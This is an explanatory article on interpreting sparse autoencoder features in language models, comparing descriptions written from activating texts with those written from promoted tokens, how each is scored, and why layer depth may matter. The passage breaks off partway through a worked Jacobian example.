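# Explaining Sparse Autoencoder Features by Their Inputs or by Their Outputs, Layer by Layer

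## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what does it mean to explain one?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to split it into parts a person can name, called features. One feature may become active when the model processes text about the Golden Gate Bridge, another when it processes a DNA sequence, and a single autoencoder can contain millions of them. Features have no labels after training, so someone has to find out what each one stands for. Since 2023, researchers have mostly used other language models to write a short description of each feature. An input-centric explanation is written from the texts that activate the feature, while an output-centric explanation is written from the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses in the model's output. The two explanations can differ a good deal.

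### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it estimates how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is the source of the account of them that interpretability researchers tend to use. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google that is often used in this literature, has 26 layers, and the larger Gemma-2 9B has 42.

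Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's position to another's, so the vector at "bank" can include information from an earlier "river". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately, using a large set of units called neurons. Each part reads the vector, computes an update and adds it to the vector, so at any point the vector equals the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. It does no computation itself, but layers pass information through it, since whatever an early layer adds remains available to every later layer unless a layer in between removes it.

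After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Raising one token's logit while the others stay the same makes the model more likely to write that token. A layer's depth is its position in the stack, given as a number or a percentage, so the thirteenth of 26 layers is at 50%.

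### From neurons to features

Most individual neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this are called polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, which amounts to a direction in the space of possible vectors. This can work because any given text involves only a few of the concepts.

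A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover those directions. It takes the vector $\mathbf{x}$ that the model has at one token, from one fixed place such as the residual stream after a certain layer, and handles it in two steps. The encoder computes an activation value for every feature $i$:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i^{\mathrm{enc}} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i^{\mathrm{enc}}\right)$$

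The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from those values:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The encoder has a vector $\mathbf{w}_i^{\mathrm{enc}}$ for each feature $i$. The dot product of this vector with $\mathbf{x}$ measures how far $\mathbf{x}$ points in the same direction, $b_i^{\mathrm{enc}}$ shifts the activation threshold, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The decoder has a direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's activation, sums the results, and adds a constant $\mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}}$.

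Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$$

The left-hand term penalizes reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes feature activity, so that few features are active at a time, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without the penalty, the autoencoder could reproduce its input without disentangling anything. Newer designs achieve sparsity in other ways, such as keeping only the $K$ largest activations and setting the rest to zero, but they still have an encoder and a decoder.

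This form of the loss comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest autoencoder has about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300, or less than one in a hundred thousand, are active on an average token. About 65% of its features never became active over a sample of ten million tokens. The reconstruction accounts for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, so as much as 35% could lie outside the features. The team studied only one layer, halfway through the model, because they expected to find abstract features there.

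### Two sides of one feature

The equations give each feature an encoder vector, which determines when the feature fires, and a decoder direction, which determines what it contributes to the reconstruction. A feature with an activation of 5 at some token adds $5\,\mathbf{d}_i$ to the reconstruction, and one with an activation of zero adds nothing, whatever its decoder direction. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes the encoder vector as reading from the residual stream and the decoder direction as writing into it. It treats a feature as the pair of vectors, whereas earlier work usually identified a feature with its decoder direction alone.

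Liu and Deng report that the encoder and decoder vectors of features in the Gemma 2 autoencoders are closely aligned. But even if the two vectors are identical, a feature can respond to one sort of text and push the model toward another. This is because the texts that produce a given direction in the residual stream depend on all the layers before the autoencoder, while its effect on the model's output depends on all the layers after.

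Training doesn't ensure that a feature's downstream effects match the conditions that activate it, either. The loss depends on how well the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activity at one place, not on what later layers do with it. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage because the downstream effects could then serve as an independent check. They thought a good set of features must be active under interpretable conditions and have interpretable downstream effects consistent with those conditions. For each feature they examined closely, Templeton and colleagues likewise tried to show that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active and that intervening on the feature changes the model's behavior in a relevant way.

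The usual intervention is steering, which means raising a feature's activation while the model generates text. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) run a prompt up to the autoencoder's layer, add a chosen amount to only one feature's activation, decode the result and let the model continue from there. The effect depends on the amount added. For one feature, whose promoted tokens are all forms of the word "hair", a small amount has no effect, a well-chosen amount produces a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess, and a large amount makes the model repeat the word "hair" over and over.

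For some features, activating texts and steering lead to the same description. The best-known example is the feature in Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, which activates on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers increased its activation, Claude's replies began to center on the bridge. "The Golden Gate Bridge" therefore describes both what activates the feature and how it affects the output.

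### Explainer and scorer

Nobody can examine millions of features by hand. The automated alternative goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, who explained neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), before sparse autoencoders were widely used. They showed GPT-4 text on which a neuron in the older model GPT-2 had been active and asked for a short explanation. Then they gave GPT-4 only the explanation and some text, and had it predict how active the neuron would be at each token. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the explanation scored. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. The vast majority scored poorly, though over 1,000 scored at least 0.8.

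The model that writes the description is the explainer, and the model that tests it is the scorer. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the procedure to sparse autoencoders on a large scale. They run the model under study over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each feature is active. For each feature, the explainer (Llama 3.1 70B Instruct) receives 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked. One feature is active in phrases like "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back", and the explainer's description mentions prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return or reversal. A scorer then receives the description and a new mix of excerpts, and predicts which ones activate the feature. Writing descriptions for a million features would cost about $200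 at their prices.

The practice of explaining features from activating texts comes partly from researchers who inspected neurons by hand, looking for what the inputs that activated a neuron had in common. It is also convenient. Running a model over a body of text gives an activation for every feature at every token, so the explainer has ordinary text to summarize and the scorer's guesses can be compared with activations already recorded. Checking a claim about outputs requires intervening on the model, choosing how strongly to intervene, and then judging the text it produces.

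Explaining features by their inputs is convenient, but it leaves things out. A feature that the chosen text never activates gets no description. In one Gemma 2 9B autoencoder with 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in an average layer never activated over 10 million tokens. That fell to 1% when they used text closer to the autoencoder's training data. The larger omission is a feature's effects. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its method explained a neuron's response to the input text but not what the neuron did downstream. Its example was a neuron that is active on periods. That description fits whether the neuron is signaling that the next word needs a capital letter or keeping count of sentences.

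Later that year, Jing Huang and colleagues tested the GPT-4 explanations causally in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). If an explanation links a neuron to a concept, then changing the neuron should change how the model handles that concept. They found little or no such effect, even for the explanations in which GPT-4 had been most confident. The result may not hold for autoencoder features, because neurons are harder to interpret. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) still lists the practice they criticized, summarizing top-activating texts, as a prominent way to explain features, and notes that it is known to miss effects on the model's output.

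### A feature for war, in business

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give an example of a feature that can't be adequately described by its inputs or its outputs alone. The feature is active mainly on sentences about competition in finance and business. An explainer that saw only those sentences might describe it as "competitive business situations", and that description would score well because it predicts where the feature fires. But amplifying the feature promotes the concept of war, which someone using it to get more talk about business would not expect.

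Describing only the feature's output is no better. An explainer that saw only the promoted tokens would write "war", which is correct about the output, but someone who then used the feature to flag military content would mostly collect articles about companies. A fuller description is that the feature promotes "war" in business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war". In a sentence about two firms that keep raising their offers for a third, "war" is a sensible word to expect after "bidding", so a feature that detects the setting and raises that word's logit is presumably useful.

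Someone monitoring the text a model is processing needs to know which inputs activate a feature, while steering the model requires knowing how the feature affects its output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore compare MaxAct, which describes a feature from the texts that activate it most strongly, with VocabProj and TokenChange, which describe it from the tokens it promotes.

One example cannot show how often a feature's input and output sides differ. They seem to have matched closely in the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, where every feature the team found could be read as an "action feature" as well as an "input feature". For example, a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, is active on base64 strings and makes further base64 more probable. Using descriptions written from activating texts, Claude could tell a feature's promoted tokens from random ones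 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But that model has only one MLP layer, whose output goes almost straight to the unembedding. A feature in a 42-layer model may have nearly the whole network between it and the logits, or between it and the input tokens.

OpenAI noticed in 2023 that its explanations were worse for larger models, "possibly because later layers are harder to explain". Features in later layers may instead have good explanations that activating texts do not reveal. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, about three-quarters of the way through, that makes the model write words to do with reputation. They could not find a simple description of the inputs that activate it. The feature is active wherever such words are likely to come next. To describe all those places, an explainer would have to approximate much of the computation the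 model has done up to that point, but it could describe the effect on the output in one word. If many late features are like this, low scores for their input-centric explanations may be due more to the kind of explanation chosen than to the layer being hard to explain. The better kind of explanation may therefore depend on depth.

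## How are the two kinds of explanation written and scored?

MaxAct, VocabProj and TokenChange differ in the evidence they give the explainer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried all three methods on the same features, mostly from Gemma-2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, with GPT-4o mini as the explainer. They checked how well each description fits the inputs that activate the feature, and how well it fits the feature's effect on the output.

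### MaxAct

MaxAct starts from a record of every feature's activations over a large body of text. For each feature, a program selects the passages with the highest activations, sometimes with a few weaker ones, and the explainer describes what they have in common. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mostly used existing descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs features. As a check, they wrote their own for 1,080 features, using the top five sentences for each. Of the new descriptions, 48% passed the input test explained below, compared with 46% of Neuronpedia's.

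The choice of passages can greatly affect how well a description scores. Paulo and colleagues discuss a feature whose top passages led to a description about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Passages from the feature's whole range of activations led to a broader description that also included "buff" and the television show Buffy. The broader description predicted the feature's activity much better, with 95% accuracy against 80% on fuzzing, another score explained below. For a second feature, the top passages worked better. They were about food, and a description along those lines reached 89%. From the mixed passages, the explainer wrote a vague description about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 57%, close to guessing. Over some 500 features, passages from the whole range did slightly better, with a median of 77% against 73%. A low score for an input-centric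 explanation may therefore be due to the sample of texts rather than the feature.

### VocabProj

VocabProj needs no text at all. It multiplies the feature's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, the same matrix that turns the model's final vector into logits:

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d}_i)$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies to every vector just before the unembedding. The result $\mathbf{w}$ has one number for each token in the vocabulary, which is high when the feature's direction points the same way as that token's row of the unembedding matrix. The explainer receives the tokens with the 50 highest and 50 lowest numbers and looks for a theme. For one feature in layer 23 of Gemma-2 2B, the top tokens all relate to games and players, and the resulting explanation was "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics".

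Researchers call this use of the unembedding matrix the logit lens. It treats the feature as if it were added to the residual stream after the last layer. This ignores how later layers process the feature, so the token list is only an estimate of the feature's effect. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "geometric proxy".

The projection can also start from the feature's encoder vector instead of its decoder direction, or use the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors at the bottom of the model, instead of the unembedding. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the variants and chose the decoder and the unembedding. For Gemma-2 2B, 41% of those descriptions passed the input test, compared with 37% with the embedding matrix. But the input test is an odd way to choose between versions of an output-centric method, and a different version might predict outputs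 better.

### TokenChange

TokenChange measures the effect instead of estimating it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues take 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each from The Pile, a large public collection of text, and record the model's logits at every position. Then they clamp the feature, which means holding its activation at a chosen value $m$ at every position, and run the same prompts again. For each token $t$ in the vocabulary they average the change in its logit $\ell_t$ over all $N$ positions, about a thousand of them:

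$$\Delta_i(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\ell_t^{(n)}(f_i = m) - \ell_t^{(n)}\right]$$

The explainer receives a list of the 20 tokens that rise most and the 20 that fall most. Since all the later layers run as usual, the list includes the feature's effects through those layers.

The random prompts are the weak point, because most of them have nothing to do with the feature. A feature that promotes "war" in sentences about business might be tested on recipes and computer code. Liu and colleagues instead intervene on texts where the feature is already active, to learn what it does where it normally fires.

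Both methods can only describe what tokens can express. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of positional features, which respond to a token's place in the text rather than its meaning. These are rare; in 2024, EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' work, found that they made up fewer than one in a thousand features in any layer of GPT-2. Features for things like grammatical structure or long-range context may be a bigger problem, since no short list of words can describe them.

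The explainer's input also doesn't show which tokens rose and which fell. A description can therefore name something the feature suppresses, in which case amplifying the feature to get more of it would produce less.

### Combining the evidence

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combine the methods in two main ways. In Ensemble Raw, the explainer receives the raw evidence from several methods at once, such as five activating sentences and a list of VocabProj tokens, and writes one description that covers both the trigger and the effect. In Ensemble Concat, each method produces its own description and a program joins them end to end. The researchers also had a language model merge the finished descriptions into a smoother one, but this did worse in every comparison.

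Which combination is better depends on the test. For features of Llama 3.1 8B's MLP layers, raw combinations of all three methods passed the input test 63% of the time and the output test 52% of the time, while joined descriptions passed 39% and 56% of the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that the description's length and format cause the difference. A simpler reason for the 39% may be that a language model writes the input test's sentences to fit the description. If two of the three joined parts describe the feature's output, some of the sentences will be about that output, whether or not they activate the feature.

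### What the methods cost

Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate how many floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) it takes to describe every MLP neuron in a model. For MaxAct, they assume 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens, the sample Neuronpedia uses.

| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | Gemma-2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| VocabProj | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
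| TokenChange | 9.9 × 10¹³ | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |

By these figures, MaxAct uses about 140 to 400 times as much compute as the output-centric methods, and the gap grows to seven or eight orders of magnitude if MaxAct has to scan all of The Pile.

The TokenChange figures look far too low to cover every feature. Each feature needs its own clamped run, and Gemma-2 2B has roughly 240,000 MLP neurons. The paper's rule of thumb is six operations per parameter, which gives about 12 billion operations per token. Processing a single token per neuron would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations, nearly thirty times the figure in the table, and TokenChange uses about a thousand tokens per feature. Explaining all the neurons would therefore take more compute with TokenChange than with MaxAct.

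Which method takes less compute depends on how many features one wants to describe. A MaxAct scan takes the same compute for one feature as for all of them, so it is more efficient when there are many features to describe. TokenChange is more efficient when there are few. VocabProj takes little compute either way, at about a billion operations per feature. Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off when they replaced the scan with a test that puts every token of the vocabulary into a very short prompt to see which ones activate the feature. This test takes 87% less input than Neuronpedia's scan for one feature, but it took 86% more for the 100 features in their experiment, including follow-up probes for a few difficult ones.

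### Scoring a description against inputs

The oldest scoring method is simulation, the token-by-token prediction that OpenAI introduced for neurons. Its score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

Simulation takes a lot of compute, and it scores broad descriptions too highly. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it also covers "bus stop", while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it misses "won't stop". A scorer given the broad description could mark every "stop" and still get a high correlation, because researchers usually take many of the test texts from those that activate the feature most.

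Paulo and colleagues treat a description as a classifier that should separate texts that activate a feature from texts that don't. In detection, the scorer reads the description and five passages at a time, and answers 1 for each passage it thinks activates the feature and 0 for the rest. They test each description on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range, and 100 non-activating ones, so random guessing is right about half the time. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature. To make the incorrect examples, they mark about as many tokens as in the correct ones, chosen at random from those where the feature is inactive.

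Fuzzing and detection scores reveal different mistakes. For one feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B, the explainer wrote that it responds to verbs linking a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. This description scored 90% on fuzzing and 43% on detection. It identifies the right tokens, such as "is" in "this is technically correct syntax", but such verbs appear in so many sentences that it doesn't help predict which passages activate the feature. Simulation can be an even stricter test. A description of another feature as web links with query parameters scored 97% on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer had to identify which part of each link was active.

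Paulo and colleagues put the cost of scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B at $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and between $3,600 and $18,700 for simulation. The cheaper scores don't seem to be worse. When people rated 81 descriptions, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. But all three methods score broad descriptions too highly, because most features are active on so little text that a random passage seldom contains anything resembling the trigger. For example, if a feature is described as active on "stop" but is inactive on "bus stop", the random passages will rarely include a "bus stop" that would reveal the error.

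### The input test

For the scores above, the scorer judges existing texts, but in the input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, a language model writes new texts from the description. The idea builds on *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, which treated GPT-4's explanations as predictions about when a neuron would be active. Even for the 0.6% of neurons whose explanations GPT-4 itself scored highest, only 64% of the predicted activations occurred.

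For each description, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones that should not. The model under study reads all ten. The activation for a sentence is the highest value the feature reaches at any token in it, because a feature for "stop" should be silent on every other word. The description passes if the average is higher for the first five:

$$\bar{m}_{\text{activating}} > \bar{m}_{\text{neutral}}$$

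The paper acknowledges that this all-or-nothing threshold may oversimplify. A description passes whether its sentences average 8 against 0 for the neutral ones, or 0.2 against 0.1, and one good sentence out of five can be enough. The neutral sentences are also easy to beat, because Gemini is told to make them completely unrelated to the description. The description "the word 'stop'" would pass as long as one of its sentences happened to contain "don't stop".

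A wrong description passes less than half the time. Most features are inactive on most sentences, so a wrong description usually scores zero on both sets of sentences, and a tie counts as a failure. For GPT-2's MLP features, only 6% of VocabProj descriptions passed. Liu and colleagues use a stricter check that replaces the unrelated sentences with near misses. At least 80% of the sentences that fit the description must activate the feature, and at least 80% of the near misses must not activate it.

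### Steering strength and KL divergence

To score a description against outputs, researchers have to steer the model, and then they have to decide how hard. The standard measure of how much steering has changed the model's predictions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If $P(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ without steering and $Q(t)$ is its probability with steering, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

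The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same, and it grows as they become more different. If a model initially gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, steering that shifts them to 81% and 19% gives a divergence of about 0.25, and a shift to 90% and 10% gives about 0.5.

Paulo and colleagues explain why features need to be compared at a fixed steering strength. Strong enough steering makes the model produce the same few words whatever the prompt, so almost any feature has an effect that is easy to describe. Without a fixed strength, a score would mostly reflect how strongly the feature was steered.

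Adding the same amount to every feature doesn't solve this, because the same amount can be tiny in one place and enormous in another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured the average length of the residual-stream vectors at one layer in each of three models and found about 1,577 in a small Qwen model, 772 in Gemma-2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a vector of length 10 would have little effect in the Qwen model but would seriously disturb the Llama model. With KL matching, researchers adjust the amount for each feature so that every feature shifts the model's predictions equally far.

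Papers still differ in how they test steering. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) steers every feature at a fixed strength of 5. GPT-5.1 then rates, on a five-point scale, how much closer the steered text is to the expected concept. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) compares steering methods when they shift the output distribution by the same amount.

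Matching the steering strength still tests a feature at only one strength, and a feature can have a different kind of effect at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Qwen feature that, judging by the texts that most activate it, seems to represent an AI's disclaimers about itself. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. When they turned the feature up to a moderate strength, the model took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of the samples were fully coherent. At twice that strength, the disclaimers were gone. They got a cleaner result by turning down a feature in Gemma, which made the model replace its disclaimers with talk of "we".

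### The output test

Gur-Arieh and colleagues test a description against outputs by asking a judge model to match it to text generated while the feature is clamped. They clamp the feature while the model continues three open-ended prompts, "I think", "We" and "The explanation is simple:", for up to 25 tokens each. They do this at four strengths, two positive and two negative, chosen so that the KL divergence for the next token averages 0.25 or 0.5 over the three prompts. This gives twelve texts, and they generate twelve more for each of two other features picked at random. The judge, GPT-4o mini, receives the description and the three sets of texts and has to say which set belongs to the described feature, so random guessing would be right one third of the time.

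In the published example, the description is about urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions. With the feature turned up, the continuation of "We" begins with the United States being "in the midst of a public health emergency". With the feature turned down, the texts are about films, job applications and website users. Only the six texts with the feature turned up are about a crisis. Four mention an epidemic, and the other two are about an invasion of worms in a barn and a "migration crisis". The judge has to find the theme in those six fragments, some of which are garbled. Stronger steering would make the theme more obvious, but at a divergence of 1, a feature for purchasing made the model repeat "buy" and "purchase" over and over. Stronger steering was rejected because such text isn't probable model behavior.

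They call the output test "fairly noisy". Each description gets a single forced choice, and a useless one still passes a third of the time by chance. If half of a set of descriptions pass, the judge may have truly recognized only a quarter of them and guessed right on a third of the rest. They deal with the noise by testing thousands of features, which reduces the uncertainty to two or three percentage points for most averages over a whole model. But they sampled only 40 features per layer from each autoencoder, and the uncertainty for a group of 40 is about 15 points either way.

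The judge, GPT-4o mini, seems good enough. It did better than three graduate students on the same matching task for 100 features. In a separate exercise, six students rated how well descriptions fit a feature's inputs and its effects. As in the automated tests, MaxAct did better than VocabProj on inputs and worse on outputs, although VocabProj's lead on outputs was smaller than expected. The paper's suggested explanation is that people may find it hard to spot a subtle effect spread over a dozen texts.

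### One description through both tests

One feature from the previous section is active on sentences about business competition and promotes the word "war". An explainer given only the activating sentences might write "competition between companies". The details that follow are made up, but the steps are those of the two tests.

For the input test, Gemini writes five sentences such as "Two supermarket chains cut their prices to win customers" and five such as "The cat slept on the windowsill". The feature's highest activations in the first group are 6, 5, 0, 7 and 4, an average of 4.4. In the second group they are all 0, so the description passes easily.

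For the output test, the model continues the three prompts with the feature clamped. After "We" it writes about having to defend the border, and after "I think" it writes that the war will be over by winter. One of the two random features produces texts about baking, and the other produces texts about a website and its customers. The judge's instructions are to look for the words or ideas in the description and to avoid far-fetched connections. The war texts contain no companies, but the website texts contain one, so the judge picks the website texts and the description fails.

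The result depends partly on which random features are drawn. If the second random feature had been about birds, the judge might have decided that war is at least a form of competition and picked the right set. The description would then have passed, although it would be no more useful for steering the model toward business.

### The intervention score

Paulo and colleagues do without the line-up. Their intervention score measures how much more likely a description becomes once the scorer has read the steered text:

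$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mathcal{G}_I(x)} \log p(z \mid y') \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{G}(x)} \log p(z \mid y)\,\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $z$ is the description, $y'$ is a continuation the model writes with steering, and $y$ is one it writes without steering. $\mathcal{G}_I$ and $\mathcal{G}$ are the distributions of $y'$ and $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The scorer, Llama 3.1 8B, reads a passage followed by a sentence stating that the passage "contains an amplified amount of" $z$, and $p(z \mid y)$ is the probability it gives to $z$ in that sentence. If "reputation" has a probability of 2% after a steered passage and 0.5% after an ordinary one, the difference in logarithms is $\ln 4$, about 1.4. If steering doesn't change the text, the score is about zero.

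The procedure takes 30 prompts for each feature from texts that activate it, and cuts each off at the first token where the feature is active. Steering begins there, and the model generates up to eight more tokens. A search program adjusts the steering until the average KL divergence is within about 10% of the target. To write the descriptions, the explainer is given the next tokens that became more likely under steering on each of ten other prompts. This is similar to TokenChange, except that it uses texts where the feature is active even without steering.

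Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with two controls, one in which they shuffled the descriptions among features and one in which they ran the procedure on an autoencoder with random directions. Real features with their own descriptions scored higher than either control, most clearly when the steering was stronger. This score measures how well a description fits, whereas the output test records only whether it passes or fails and gives a poor description a one-in-three chance of passing. However, the score depends on the word probabilities of a fairly small model, which may not reflect a connection that a person would see.

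### The DAFI Output score

Liu and colleagues score the tokens directly and don't have the model write anything. Their system, DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation), is an agent that writes descriptions of a feature's inputs and outputs, tests them and revises them. To test an output description, it steers the feature in texts where the feature is already active and keeps the 30 tokens whose logits rise most, $T^+$, and the 30 whose logits fall most, $T^-$. A judge marks each token with $a_v = 1$ if it fits the description and $a_v = 0$ if it doesn't. With $\Delta(v)$ as the change in a token's logit, the score is

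$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_{v \in T^+} a_v\,\Delta(v) \;-\; \sum_{v \in T^-} a_v\,|\Delta(v)|}{\sum_{v \in T^+} \Delta(v)}$$

The first sum raises the score when a description covers promoted tokens, and the second lowers it when the description also covers suppressed tokens. The highest possible score is 1, and a description passes at 0.5. A description that mostly fits suppressed tokens can score below zero.

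Here is an example with invented numbers, for a feature that is active on text about cats:

| Token | Logit change | Fits "affectionate words"? | Fits "adjectives for animals"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cute | +4 | yes | yes |
| lovely | +3 | yes | yes |
| furry | +2 | no | yes |
| Tuesday | +1 | no | no |
| fierce | −3 | no | yes |
| wild | −2 | no | yes |

The promoted tokens add up to 10. "Affectionate words" covers 7 of that and no suppressed tokens, so it scores 0.7 and passes. "Adjectives for animals" covers more of the promoted total, 9, but it also covers the suppressed tokens "fierce" and "wild", which subtract 5, so it scores 0.4 and fails.

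The score includes a penalty because, without one, the agent could do well in the first version with a description so broad that it fitted nearly everything. That version counted only how many of the top ten promoted tokens a description covered. The second version added the suppressed tokens and widened the list to 30. The third adjusts the steering for each feature, since the size of logit changes varies across features and layers.

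Liu and colleagues also had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeat the judging for 250 features. It agreed with the original judge on 87% of the pass-or-fail decisions, which gives some protection against the quirks of one judge. The second judge doesn't correct for DAFI's ability to revise a description for up to ten rounds using the DAFI Output score as feedback, while TokenChange writes only one description. When DAFI beats TokenChange on that score, some of the lead may come from optimizing for it.

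## Why might depth change which explanation works?

The deeper a feature is in the model, the more layers come before it and the fewer come after. In Gemma-2 2B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 25, a feature in layer 3 is four layers from the input tokens and has 22 layers after it. A feature in layer 24 is 25 layers from the input tokens and has only one layer after it. One would therefore expect input-centric explanations to work best for early features and output-centric explanations for late ones.

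### What later layers do to a feature

Suppose someone raises the activation of a feature with decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$ by a small amount $\alpha$. The residual-stream vector at that layer, $\mathbf{h}_\ell$, changes by $\alpha\mathbf{d}$. Every later layer then processes a slightly different vector, so the final vector $\mathbf{h}_L$ changes as well. To first order, which means for changes so small that the effect is proportional to $\alpha$, the change is

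$$\Delta\mathbf{h}_L \approx \alpha J\mathbf{d}, \qquad J = \frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_L}{\partial \mathbf{h}_\ell}$$

The matrix $J$ is called the Jacobian. Its entries give the change in each coordinate of the final vector per unit of change in each coordinate of $\mathbf{h}_\ell$. Multiplying by the unembedding matrix gives the change in the logits:

$$\Delta\,\text{logits} \approx \alpha\,W_U J\mathbf{d}$$

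*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) uses this formula to study Anthropic's Claude models and calls the method the Jacobian lens. VocabProj computes $W_U\mathbf{d}$, without $J$. According to *U-Space* (2026), the logit lens "implicitly approximates" the layers in between as the identity matrix $I$, which leaves every vector unchanged.

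How much this matters depends on how far $J$ is from $I$. Each layer adds an update to the vector it receives, so the Jacobian of layer $k$ alone is $I + U_k$, where $U_k$ describes how the update responds to a change in the vector. The full Jacobian is the product over the remaining layers:

$$J = (I + U_L)(I + U_{L-1})\cdots(I + U_{\ell+1})$$

For Gemma-2 2B, $J$ has 22 of these factors for a feature in layer 3 and one for a feature in layer 24. After the last layer there are none, so $J = I$ and the projection matches the true effect, apart from normalization. The model rescales the whole residual-stream vector before the unembedding, while VocabProj rescales only the feature's direction. Adding a feature usually makes the whole vector longer, so the model's rescaling shrinks the vector's other components. Tokens that were already likely can therefore become slightly less likely, even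 if they are unrelated to the feature.

The formula doesn't guarantee that the two will converge steadily, because a single late layer could make a large update. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the last layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is heavily specialized for adjusting next-token predictions. They leave it out of $J$ by default because including it sometimes made the results noisier.

### A worked example

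Suppose a model's vectors have two coordinates. The logit of "primary" equals the first coordinate, and the logit of "school" equals the second. A feature with direction $\mathbf{d} = (1, 0)$ gets a VocabProj score of 1 for "primary" and 0 for "school", so an explainer would describe it as promoting "primary".

Now suppose that the later layers have learned that "school" often follows "primary". They leave the first coordinate alone and add 1.5 times its value to the second:

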